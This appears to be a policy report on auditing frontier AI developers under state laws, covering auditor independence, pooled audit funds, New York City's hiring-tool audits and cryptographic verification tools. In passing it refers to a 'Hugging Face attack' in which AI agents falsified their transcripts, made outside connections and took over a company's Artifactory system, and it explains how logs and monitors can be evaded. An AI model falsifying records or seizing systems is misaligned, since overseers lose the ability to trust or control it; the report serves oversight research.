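An early draft of SB 813 offered developers a much bigger reward for having their AI models certified by private bodies. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes how a certificate would have given the developer a legal presumption in its favor when someone sued over harm. By January 2026 the bill, with Fathom as its source, proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced" standards for systems that did substantially better. The final act contains neither the commission nor the presumption.

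The argument for the presumption is that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. Audits are expensive and may uncover embarrassing facts, so a developer may well skip one if the law doesn't require it. To get a certificate with legal force, it might agree to meet a higher standard than the law requires. Certification would also let experts decide before a release whether the company had taken reasonable care, instead of leaving that to a jury years later.

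One argument against it is that the person who was harmed would have to overcome a private body's judgment without having seen the evidence behind it. The certificate might also be based on tests of an older version of the model, or of a use quite different from the one that caused the harm.

A presumption would also give companies more reason to look for a lenient certifier. If a developer expected lawsuits to cost it $100 million and a certificate would halve that, the certificate would be worth $50 million, or 50 times the price of a $1 million audit. A certifier that often refused certificates would soon lose its customers. This objection is hard to answer as long as companies choose their own certifiers, so legislators were probably right to drop the idea. A presumption would be easier to defend if a public body chose the certifier.

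The enacted text is more modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury could therefore give a careful audit much more weight than a superficial one. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut's pilot also offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

### Why it matters who chooses

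California and Illinois forbid auditors from accepting a fee that depends on the result of an audit. This stops the most direct form of bribery, but an auditor also wants the company to hire it again the next year. An auditor with five clients that each pay $1 million loses a fifth of its income when one leaves. The Illinois audit clause lets a developer change auditors every year without explaining why or disclosing that it first approached a stricter firm.

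Even developers who are confident in their own safety work have reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a tougher auditor's report will usually be more useful to the attorney general. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to consider the role of legal privilege in audits.

Kalkar and colleagues compare the current market for AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors relied on those ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market. AI auditing could fail in the same way, but an Illinois audit has one advantage over a credit rating because the company has to publish much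 of the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

Letting developers choose their auditors has some advantages, because they can check whether an auditor has the right skills and can keep secrets, and they can dismiss one that does poor work. Companies in other industries choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the results useful. But in the United States a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects those auditors' work. Nobody yet inspects the work of frontier AI auditors in this way. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

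Personal ties and shared views can bias auditors, as money can. The people who evaluate frontier models often know the people who build them, and many agree with them about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". An auditor from this circle might examine biological weapons risk with great care and overlook a problem that neither the auditor nor the developer considers important. Changing how auditors are paid wouldn't help much with this, but including people from outside the circle might.

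### Other ways to choose and pay an auditor

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay into a common fund instead of paying their auditors directly. The law would require each developer to pay an evaluation fee in advance, based on how much work its models were likely to need. One body would decide which IVOs were qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would then ask qualified IVOs for plans, compare the prices of those that were technically good enough, and assign one IVO to each company. The company could object that an auditor had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose a replacement. The fund would pay the auditor for reaching agreed stages of the work, such as finishing data collection, regardless of its findings. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, and neither the company nor the first auditor could veto those tests.

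The fund wouldn't cost developers much. If five developers each needed a $1 million audit, and the reserve and administration added half as much again, the fund would need $7.5 million a year, or $1.5 million per company. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. It makes more sense to base each developer's fee on the auditor's workload than on the developer's revenue. The state laws count the revenue of affiliates, so a revenue-based fee for Google would depend largely on its advertising sales, which have little to do with how hard its models are to audit.

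Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing institutions, which support their plan to different degrees.

| Institution | Who pays | What AI auditing could borrow | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB (inspects US financial auditors) | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | A compulsory fee and regular checks of auditors' work | The fee pays for oversight; companies still choose and pay their own auditors |
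| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drug companies, through fees since 1992 | Companies pay for a review but don't choose the reviewer | A state would need its own expert staff |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | The regulator can order an expert review and appoint the expert | Someone has to decide when a review is needed |
| Meta Oversight Board (reviews content decisions) | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | A trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts | The board depends on Meta to add money |
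| International Accord (safety of garment workers) | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Several companies share the cost | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute (studies air pollution) | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate committees choose and review the research | It uses some public money |

None of these institutions does everything the proposed fund would do. People cite the PCAOB most often, but it is mainly evidence in favor of inspecting auditors. The FDA comes closer to separating payment from the choice of reviewer, because drug companies pay for review by an agency they can't replace with a friendlier one. But FDA reviewers are public employees, and no state employs enough people to examine several frontier laboratories.

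Having a public body assign the auditor would remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the company, even without a fund. A state agency could appoint an auditor from an approved list and bill the developer, much as the UK regulator can. The state would need to understand the market well enough to choose, and a hostile governor could use the power to harass a company. Publishing the selection rules and letting developers object to an auditor with a conflict of interest would reduce this danger.

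**Rotation** limits how close an auditor and a company can become, because an auditor that must leave after three years has less to gain from protecting the relationship. But each new auditor would have to learn the company's systems from scratch, and a thief would have more people to target. With only four or five qualified auditors, a strict rotation rule could leave a company with nobody eligible.

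Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, because someone harmed by a bad audit could sue. But it works poorly for the disasters these laws address. An auditor that earned $1 million from a company couldn't pay for $1 billion of damage, and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Full immunity, however, would remove this reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, which seems a reasonable compromise once such practices exist.

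Publishing audit results lets outsiders compare auditors. If one firm audits five companies for three years and never reports a material deviation, customers and officials can ask why. Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement after each evaluation on what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limitations. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. They would also let an auditor conclude that it had too little evidence to decide, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. California could use this idea now because AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe gaps in access, though only in a report to the company.

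Having a public body assign auditors would probably help most, because it directly addresses the company's power to replace a strict auditor. Illinois already charges registered developers a share of the cost of running the law. Legislators could create an audit fund by adding the cost of audits to that charge, and let the emergency management agency appoint the auditors. They would have to amend SB 315, and companies that accepted the audit expecting to choose the auditor might well resist.

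### What happened when New York City required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to hire independent auditors. An auditor must check the tool every year for race and gender bias, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The audit uses an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb limit in discrimination cases.

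*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers are supposed to give job applicants.

The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether theirs do. An employer that hasn't posted an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and the researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most tools may be that fair, but the same pattern would appear if employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

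Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law didn't clearly define an independent auditor, so people disagreed about who counted as one and what the job involved. Auditors also struggled to get data, and industry lobbying had narrowed which tools the law covered.

Enforcement was weak as well. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. When the comptroller's staff looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

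Illinois avoids the worst of these defects. Companies above set thresholds for computing and revenue must register with the state, so officials can compare the register with the audit reports they receive and notice a missing report much more easily than in New York City. Companies still count their own computing, but the best-known developers could hardly claim to fall below the threshold. Illinois also gives auditors a right to the materials they need, and requires companies to send their redacted reports to the attorney general, who doesn't have to wait for a complaint.

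Illinois's law shares two weaknesses with New York City's. It defines a competent auditor loosely, though better than the city does, and it lets the company choose the auditor. Neither law makes a company stop using a system because of a bad audit. An Illinois developer can publish a critical report and keep selling its model. A New York City employer can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the tool, although discrimination laws still apply.

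### Are there enough auditors?

The number of people needed is fairly small. If one expert costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues imply that the budget for a basic Level 1 audit would pay for roughly one to two years of one person's work, and the $1 million for a more thorough Level 2 audit would pay for a little over three. Thorough audits of five developers would need about 17 full-time experts, and audits of ten would need about 33. These figures leave out computing costs and any work on higher levels of assurance, so the real number could easily be twice as high.

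Finding even that many suitable people may be difficult. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small, and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies already hire. The private groups that examined OpenAI's models or agents in 2026 included METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Irregular, but testing a model for dangerous abilities isn't the same as auditing a company. There appears to be no official count of such groups or their staff.

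Rules on independence shrink the pool further. A group that tested a model's safeguards before release would be an obvious candidate to audit the developer, but under AB 1405 it couldn't audit an assessment that it had materially designed or carried out for the company. This is a good rule, but when there are only a handful of expert groups, a developer that hires most of them as testers leaves few to act as auditors. The Illinois clause's only independence rule is a ban on financial interests, so a tester might be able to audit its own work there.

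Partnerships could combine an accounting firm's skill in sampling records, interviewing staff and documenting findings with a small research group's skill in testing models. Brundage and colleagues support joint teams, as do Kalkar and colleagues, who would make one organization responsible for the result. They would also approve IVOs only for particular kinds of work, so that an expert on AI tutors in schools couldn't automatically assess a model's hacking abilities.

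The lack of standards is a bigger obstacle than the lack of people. Some general standards exist, including ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that audit and certify how organizations manage AI. But Kalkar and colleagues find that no criteria or institutions yet exist for certifying AI evaluators. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and disagree about whether it had "substantially complied" without either being clearly wrong.

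Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing auditors the way forensic laboratories test their analysts, using cases with known answers. The laboratories sometimes mix these cases into ordinary work so that analysts don't know which ones are tests. A test for auditors of AI companies could plant violations in a set of company records and count how many each auditor found. If an auditor missed five of ten planted violations, its clean report on a real company would deserve much less trust. Such tests would measure skill directly, and states could start using them before anyone agrees on a complete set of standards.

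Several of the paper's authors belong to organizations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the outcome. The paper also calls for IVOs to cover everyday uses such as hiring and education, and objects to the current focus on catastrophic risk. This wider role has a drawback for the frontier laws, because hospitals, employers and schools would need the same few experts as frontier audits. In the longer run, it could lead more people to become auditors than demand from five or ten developers would.

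### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges, including access to models before release. Later that month Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

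An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can see things that a yearly auditor would miss. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, so a company could make six releases between audits. An on-site evaluator could watch managers make each decision, might hear in conversation about early customers or a skipped test, and could raise a concern while there was still time to delay a release.

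The same closeness threatens the embedded evaluators' independence. The company decides who comes in, what they can see and when they leave, and after a few months the evaluators may think of its staff as colleagues. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger group of outside auditors with more independence but less access. The two could work together, with an outside auditor checking whether the company acted on what its embedded evaluators told it.

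Accenture has the staff and management experience to build an evaluation practice quickly, which would help with the shortage of auditors. But it also helps other businesses adopt AI. If it earned substantial fees from work connected with Anthropic's products, a critical evaluation could cost it much more than the evaluation contract is worth. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate, following a rule that Congress imposed on financial auditors in 2002. Illinois has no such rule, so Accenture's eligibility to audit Anthropic there could depend on how a court interpreted "financial interest".

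By the time Kalkar and colleagues wrote, the two companies' promises had led to disputes over publishing the evaluators' findings. On 15 October, Anthropic said it would provide "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks". Kalkar and colleagues call this wording vague, and it doesn't specify who decides how much access is enough. If evaluators need permission to publish even findings that reveal no secrets, they can warn the company but can't warn the public without its consent.

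Even Wijk and colleagues, who didn't depend on OpenAI for pay, worried about discouraging future invitations when they wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators would feel this pressure every day. A contract could reduce it by listing the only permitted reasons for redaction, letting an outside arbitrator settle disputes, and preventing the company from ending an evaluator's access because of an unwelcome finding.

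Developers could make these promises enforceable without a new law. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote its evaluators' access and publication rights into its safety framework, California could seek a penalty under SB 53 for any violation. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to explain the change publicly.

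## Which technical tools could prove a claim without exposing company secrets?

A company can already prove some claims about its models without handing over the weights. Well-tested tools that need little computing can show that a file or log hasn't changed since a certain date. Newer tools can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, although in November 2026 generating the proof took roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as running the model. No comparable tool can yet prove claims about how a frontier model was trained. None of the three state laws appears to require or mention these techniques.

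### Measuring a training run

Records of the chips would let an auditor check a developer's own claim about whether it has crossed the 10^26 threshold:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach 10^26 operations after 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. This would take about 116 days at 50% utilisation and about 193 days at 30%, so the auditor needs the job's measured utilisation rather than a typical figure.

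The number of chips comes from purchase orders, leases and cloud bills, and the rest comes from the software that schedules jobs. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose similar audits of the computing that cloud companies supply, to enforce US export controls. They rate the method as new, moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Its weakness is that people can fake records and even hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines already smuggled to China. An auditor should therefore check that some of the machines run.

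The auditor and the company also have to agree on which operations to count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, including repeats. If a developer used the six-operations rule of thumb and got 7 × 10^25, repeating the same share of work would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The state laws don't specify whether repeated work counts.

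Chip records show how much computing took place but not what it was for. A *training transcript* provides part of this missing information. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and records the data used between them. A verifier then repeats the training from one snapshot and checks that the result matches the next. If the developer saved 1,000 snapshots of a run of 10^26 operations, repeating one interval on 200 of the same chips would take about two weeks. Even if the transcript is accurate, the repeated result may differ slightly from the original because chips don't always round numbers in the same way.

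To rule out a hidden training run, the company would have to account for the use of all its chips, a method researchers call *compute accounting*. The verifier adds up the operations in all the declared jobs it has checked and compares the total with what the chips could have performed. In a year, the 20,000 chips could perform about 2.52 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. If the company can show that it used 1.5 × 10^26 to serve customers and 0.9 × 10^26 for training, about 0.12 × 10^26 remain unexplained. That is far too little to train a second frontier model, but adding it to the declared training run would push that run over the threshold.

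Sensors could check a company's claims without relying on its software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. A program that had learned what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised it in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce more than 50,000 false alarms a day, so a data centre would need a much less sensitive setting. The monitor can also fail without warning if the company secretly trains a model while recording the "permitted" work that the program learns from.

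*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job. A company could add up the receipts to show that no run exceeded a limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, companies or governments could get around both built-in chip features and external devices.

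Ordinary records should be enough for most state purposes. The difficult case is a company that claims to be just below the compute threshold, because uncertainty about utilisation and repeated work could easily exceed the gap.

### Is the model in use the one that was tested?

A *hash* is a digital fingerprint of a file, which an auditor could use to compare model versions. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash, and a developer can publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights themselves. The tester records the hash on the day of the test, and the developer uses a secret cryptographic key to sign a statement that the released version has the same hash. This costs almost nothing, and programmers have long used hashes to track versions of software.

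A hash of the weights doesn't cover the hidden instructions, misuse filters, search tools and server settings that also affect a model's answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that a safety claim is useful only if later readers can tell which system it was about, a property it calls *referential stability*.

They tested it with a code that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the setup that produced them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names, using the same prompt and settings every time. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes. Even the most consistent model name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of its replies.

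This is good evidence that a model's name, even with a date attached, doesn't identify a fixed system, but much weaker evidence that the models behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code depends on, and a different server might be enough to change it. But a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Anyone who had evaluated the model a week earlier couldn't tell whether the results still applied.

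Outsiders can look for such changes without the company's help by *behavioural fingerprinting*. They send a model a fixed set of questions, record the pattern of its answers, and ask the same questions again later. Ristea and Mavroudis cite an earlier tool that distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight questions. Detecting a small change within one model is harder, and a company that recognises the questions can adjust a new version to answer them like the old one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions secret and replacing them over time.

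A verifier with access to the weights can rerun some of the prompts and compare the replies. The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences between runs but still detect when a different model was used, which is the problem *DiFR* (2025) addresses. Rerunning 1% of replies adds only about 1% to the computing, but the verifier has to work inside the company or on hardware the company trusts.

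Readers could also use hashes to check whether an audit is out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A signed list of hashes covering the weights, instructions and filters would clearly show when any of them had changed. It wouldn't show whether the company had "substantially modified" the model and had to publish a new report, because a harmless correction changes a hash as much as a dangerous one does.

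A published hash doesn't prove that a company's server is running the matching model, or that a test happened. Secure hardware and cryptographic proof are the main ways to prove those things.

### Attesting to a test with secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The chip measures the software inside the enclave and signs the measurement with a key it is designed never to reveal, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*.

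Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test in which the developer doesn't have to trust the auditor with its model, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer with its questions:

1. The enclave starts from public software and sends an attestation, which both sides check.
2. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can open them. The auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program.
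3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the program.
4. The statement goes into a public log. Later, an enclave that serves customers can attest that it is running a model with the same hash.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. These had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. That cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that compares a GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.) The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. With GPUs that have their own secure mode, they think the total overhead could fall to about five times.

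Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the company that provides the secure hardware, in this case Amazon, and the software inside the enclave. Researchers have found that attackers of secure hardware in general can infer secrets from side effects such as timing, interfere with the processor while it works, or manipulate where it looks for data in memory. People with physical access to the machine are especially hard to stop, which is a problem when the company under audit owns it. Repeating the test on another maker's hardware would make a false result less likely, but it would also give thieves a second target.

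The technology doesn't yet suit the models the state laws cover. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes current systems as typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows others that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For example, it could show that a model with a certain published code gives a certain answer to a certain question.

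The company first creates a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and expresses every step as equations between whole numbers. Checking all the equations would take as long as running the model, so the verifier uses random challenges instead. A common method, *sumcheck*, checks a sum of 2^30 terms (about a billion) in 30 short rounds. In each round the company must answer a challenge it couldn't have predicted, and a false total would almost certainly lead to an inconsistent answer. In practice a program derives the challenges from a hash of the proof so far, so the company can publish a single proof for anyone to check. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not a chip maker.

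Until recently this was far too slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. A model processes the text again for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token reply one token at a time would have taken about 18 days, according to an estimate cited in *DiFR*.

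Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other.

| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5: 32 billion |
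| Proving speed on one GPU | About 2.6 tokens a second | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with running the model | Not comparable | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | Under 0.2 MB | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two overheads aren't directly comparable because they use different software as the baseline. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with FlashProve, on 24 processor threads, and 19 seconds with Sable. FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to prepare each model, and that preparation covers roughly 16 million requests.

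These speeds are enough for some safety tests. At 110 tokens a second, one GPU could prove the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 78 minutes. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token of a reply. That is enough for multiple choice, because the answer is a single letter. But FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens, so it couldn't cover the hacking tests in which an agent works for hours.

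Both systems also prove claims about a modified copy of the model. AI chips usually work with rounded decimals, and the results can vary from run to run, so both systems use models rebuilt with whole numbers. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's version at every token. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original at 86.3% of positions on one collection of text. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. A proof would therefore describe the product people use only if the company gave customers the whole-number version.

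FlashProve also doesn't cover replies that involve random choices between tokens, and the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports. FlashProve's developers used proof-checking software to verify the mathematical design, but they don't guarantee that the fast program matches it. Sable would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends it for open models, which an auditor with a suitable GPU could rerun instead.

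Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the 145-day training run would take nearly 400 years to prove on the same chips. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving how well the finished model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. Its proving time was estimated by adding up the times of separate operations on made-up data. Such a proof also wouldn't count the operations used in training.

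Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof stops a company from running a test ten times and publishing the best result. An auditor can prevent this by supplying new questions after the company has committed to a model. For most audits, watching the company rerun a sample of its tests would be cheaper than using either technology. A cryptographic proof makes more sense when many outsiders need to check the same short answer and none of them can see the model.

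### Tamper-evident logs

Auditors often depend on logs, such as the record of who used a model and when, to find out whether a company followed its framework. A *hash chain* makes a log hard to rewrite secretly because each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501, so they have to recompute the hashes in every later entry to hide the change. A company that held the only copy of the log could do this, so it has to give its latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor or a state agency, at regular intervals.

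A *Merkle tree* lets the auditor check a few records without seeing the rest. The company hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. It gives the root to the auditor. The company can later prove that a record belongs to the log by revealing that record and a small number of hashes, about 20 for a log of a million records. The auditor hashes these together and checks that the result equals the root.

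If the company altered 5% of the records after handing over the root, each random check would have a 95% chance of landing on an intact record. The chance that all 60 of 60 checks would land on intact records is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. Finding alterations to 1% of the records with the same confidence would take about 300 checks. Random checks would almost certainly miss a single incriminating entry altered among a million, so the auditor should also ask for the entries around important dates.

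This technology is mature and uses very few resources. The auditor has to trust the hash function and whoever keeps the outside copies of the root. But a hash protects a record only after it enters the log, so a hash chain would have preserved the transcripts that agents falsified during the Hugging Face attack in their falsified form.

A company, or an agent, can also leave an event out of the log. One answer is to record events at a point that the servers don't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world. Such a recording would probably have captured the agents' connections to Hugging Face, even if their transcripts left them out. It would have helped much less with their takeover of Artifactory, which OpenAI ran itself. Someone would also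 still have to work out what the recorded traffic was for.

Merkle trees can also provide a faster but weaker check of a model's calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a company commits to a model's intermediate values and then reveals a small part of them for checking. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. The verifier could miss cheating in the parts that stay hidden, and the company has to reveal a few of its weights each time.

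### Examining weights and user data in place

A *remote-query* system lets an auditor study a model's internal calculations or its users' data without taking a copy. The auditor sends the company a question or a program. The company checks that the program won't copy anything it shouldn't, runs it, and returns only the result. At the May workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a group that builds such systems, discussed a version in which the developer doesn't share its model and the auditor doesn't share its tests, which may contain sensitive or even classified material.

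Results can still reveal secrets. If an auditor asks how many of 10,001 users requested help with a virus, and then asks the same question about all of them except one, the difference between the two answers shows whether that person did. The system can refuse such pairs of questions or add small random errors to its answers, but either makes the audit less informative.

The auditor also has to trust the company to run the program on the real model and the real data. An enclave can remove some of the need for that trust. For instance, the auditor could send a deception probe into an enclave that holds the weights, and only the probe's scores would come out, with an attestation identifying the model and the probe. But the enclave couldn't show that the company had loaded all its user records unless the auditor already had a hash of the full set.

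Anthropic has described a similar arrangement for everyday use, called Confidential Inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the data. The company wants it mainly to protect its weights from theft and its users' data from exposure. If Anthropic builds it for those reasons, auditors could also use it at little extra cost.

Model size is again the main obstacle. At 4 bits per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes 200 GB, more than twice the memory of the 80 GB GPU that can run FlashProve. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025, secure modes couldn't yet span several GPUs. Nobody appears to have published the cost of a remote-query audit of a frontier model. When the evidence is documents or transcripts, reviewing it in a supervised room on the company's premises is simpler and already possible.

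### Undeclared computers and badly chosen tests

None of these tools can show whether the claim being checked is a useful one. For example, an enclave can prove that a company correctly reported its score on a useless test. Baker and colleagues describe the same problem for international agreements, where verifying that a model scored below a limit doesn't show whether the limit reduces the danger. No proof can establish that a safety framework is adequate, either.

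The tools also can't find what a company never declared. A perfect account of one data centre doesn't cover chips rented through another company, and a system that keeps no log won't show up in another system's log, however complete. Purchase records and power bills may provide clues. Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. These need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. In 2027, a state agency would probably learn more about hidden computers from an employee with whistleblower protection than from any sensor.

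### Using the evidence under present law

The state laws mostly ask for documents, and Seth and Sankarapu point out that a company can satisfy a law with documents even when no outsider can check the claims in them. The closest the laws come to asking for technical evidence is Illinois's requirement for machine-readable risk summaries and California's yearly review of whether outsiders could verify who is covered. California's Department of Technology could use its first recommendations to propose a definition that settles whether repeated operations count.

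An Illinois auditor could accept technical evidence without any change to the law. The materials the company must provide should include existing logs and hashes. The auditor could also rely on an attested test, and explain in the report which model the test covered and whose hardware it depended on. The auditor probably couldn't make a company build an enclave or a proof system it doesn't already have.

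A developer could make such evidence binding under SB 53 by promising in its framework to publish the hash of every model it tests and to release only models whose hashes match. Knowingly publishing a false hash to support a claim about catastrophic risk could also violate the law's ban on false statements.

New York's new office could try to use its rule-making power to request hashes with each report. Cal OES can't demand hashes, but it can apparently accept them with a company's confidential summaries. California's criteria for independent verification organizations, due by January 2028, could specify which kinds of proof these organizations may rely on and how they must describe its limits. In a lawsuit, an expert would probably have to explain the evidence to the court.

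The easiest useful step would be for companies to file with the state a hash of every unredacted document, which they already have to keep for five years. If the state received the hash on the day of publication, the attorney general could later confirm that the company hadn't altered the text. The company would have to add random characters to the document before hashing it, so that nobody could discover a short redaction by guessing.

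More ambitious tools need trials first. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to test advanced auditing methods with outside auditors and governments. FlashProve is a start, but according to its code repository it is an unmaintained research project, and Ticong reports that Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use it in its commercial services. The table lists the duties each tool could help check.

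| Duty | Useful tools | What they could show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the law if above 10^26 operations (all three states) | Chip records, training transcripts, compute accounting | Roughly how much computing the declared chips used | Records usable now; full accounting still experimental |
| Reporting on new and substantially modified models (all three) | Hashes, signed versions, behavioural fingerprints | That something changed, but not whether the change was substantial | Hashes mature; fingerprints can miss small or disguised changes |
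| Summarising risk assessments truthfully (all three) | Attested tests, zero-knowledge proofs | That a named model got the reported score on a named test | Demonstrated on small models or short texts |
| Following the framework (all three) | Hash chains, Merkle trees | That nobody rewrote the records of approvals and tests | Mature, if an outsider holds the hashes |
| Reporting incidents on time (all three) | Hash chains, recordings of network traffic | When an alert entered the log, and what left the data centre | Hash chains mature; traffic recording still a proposal |
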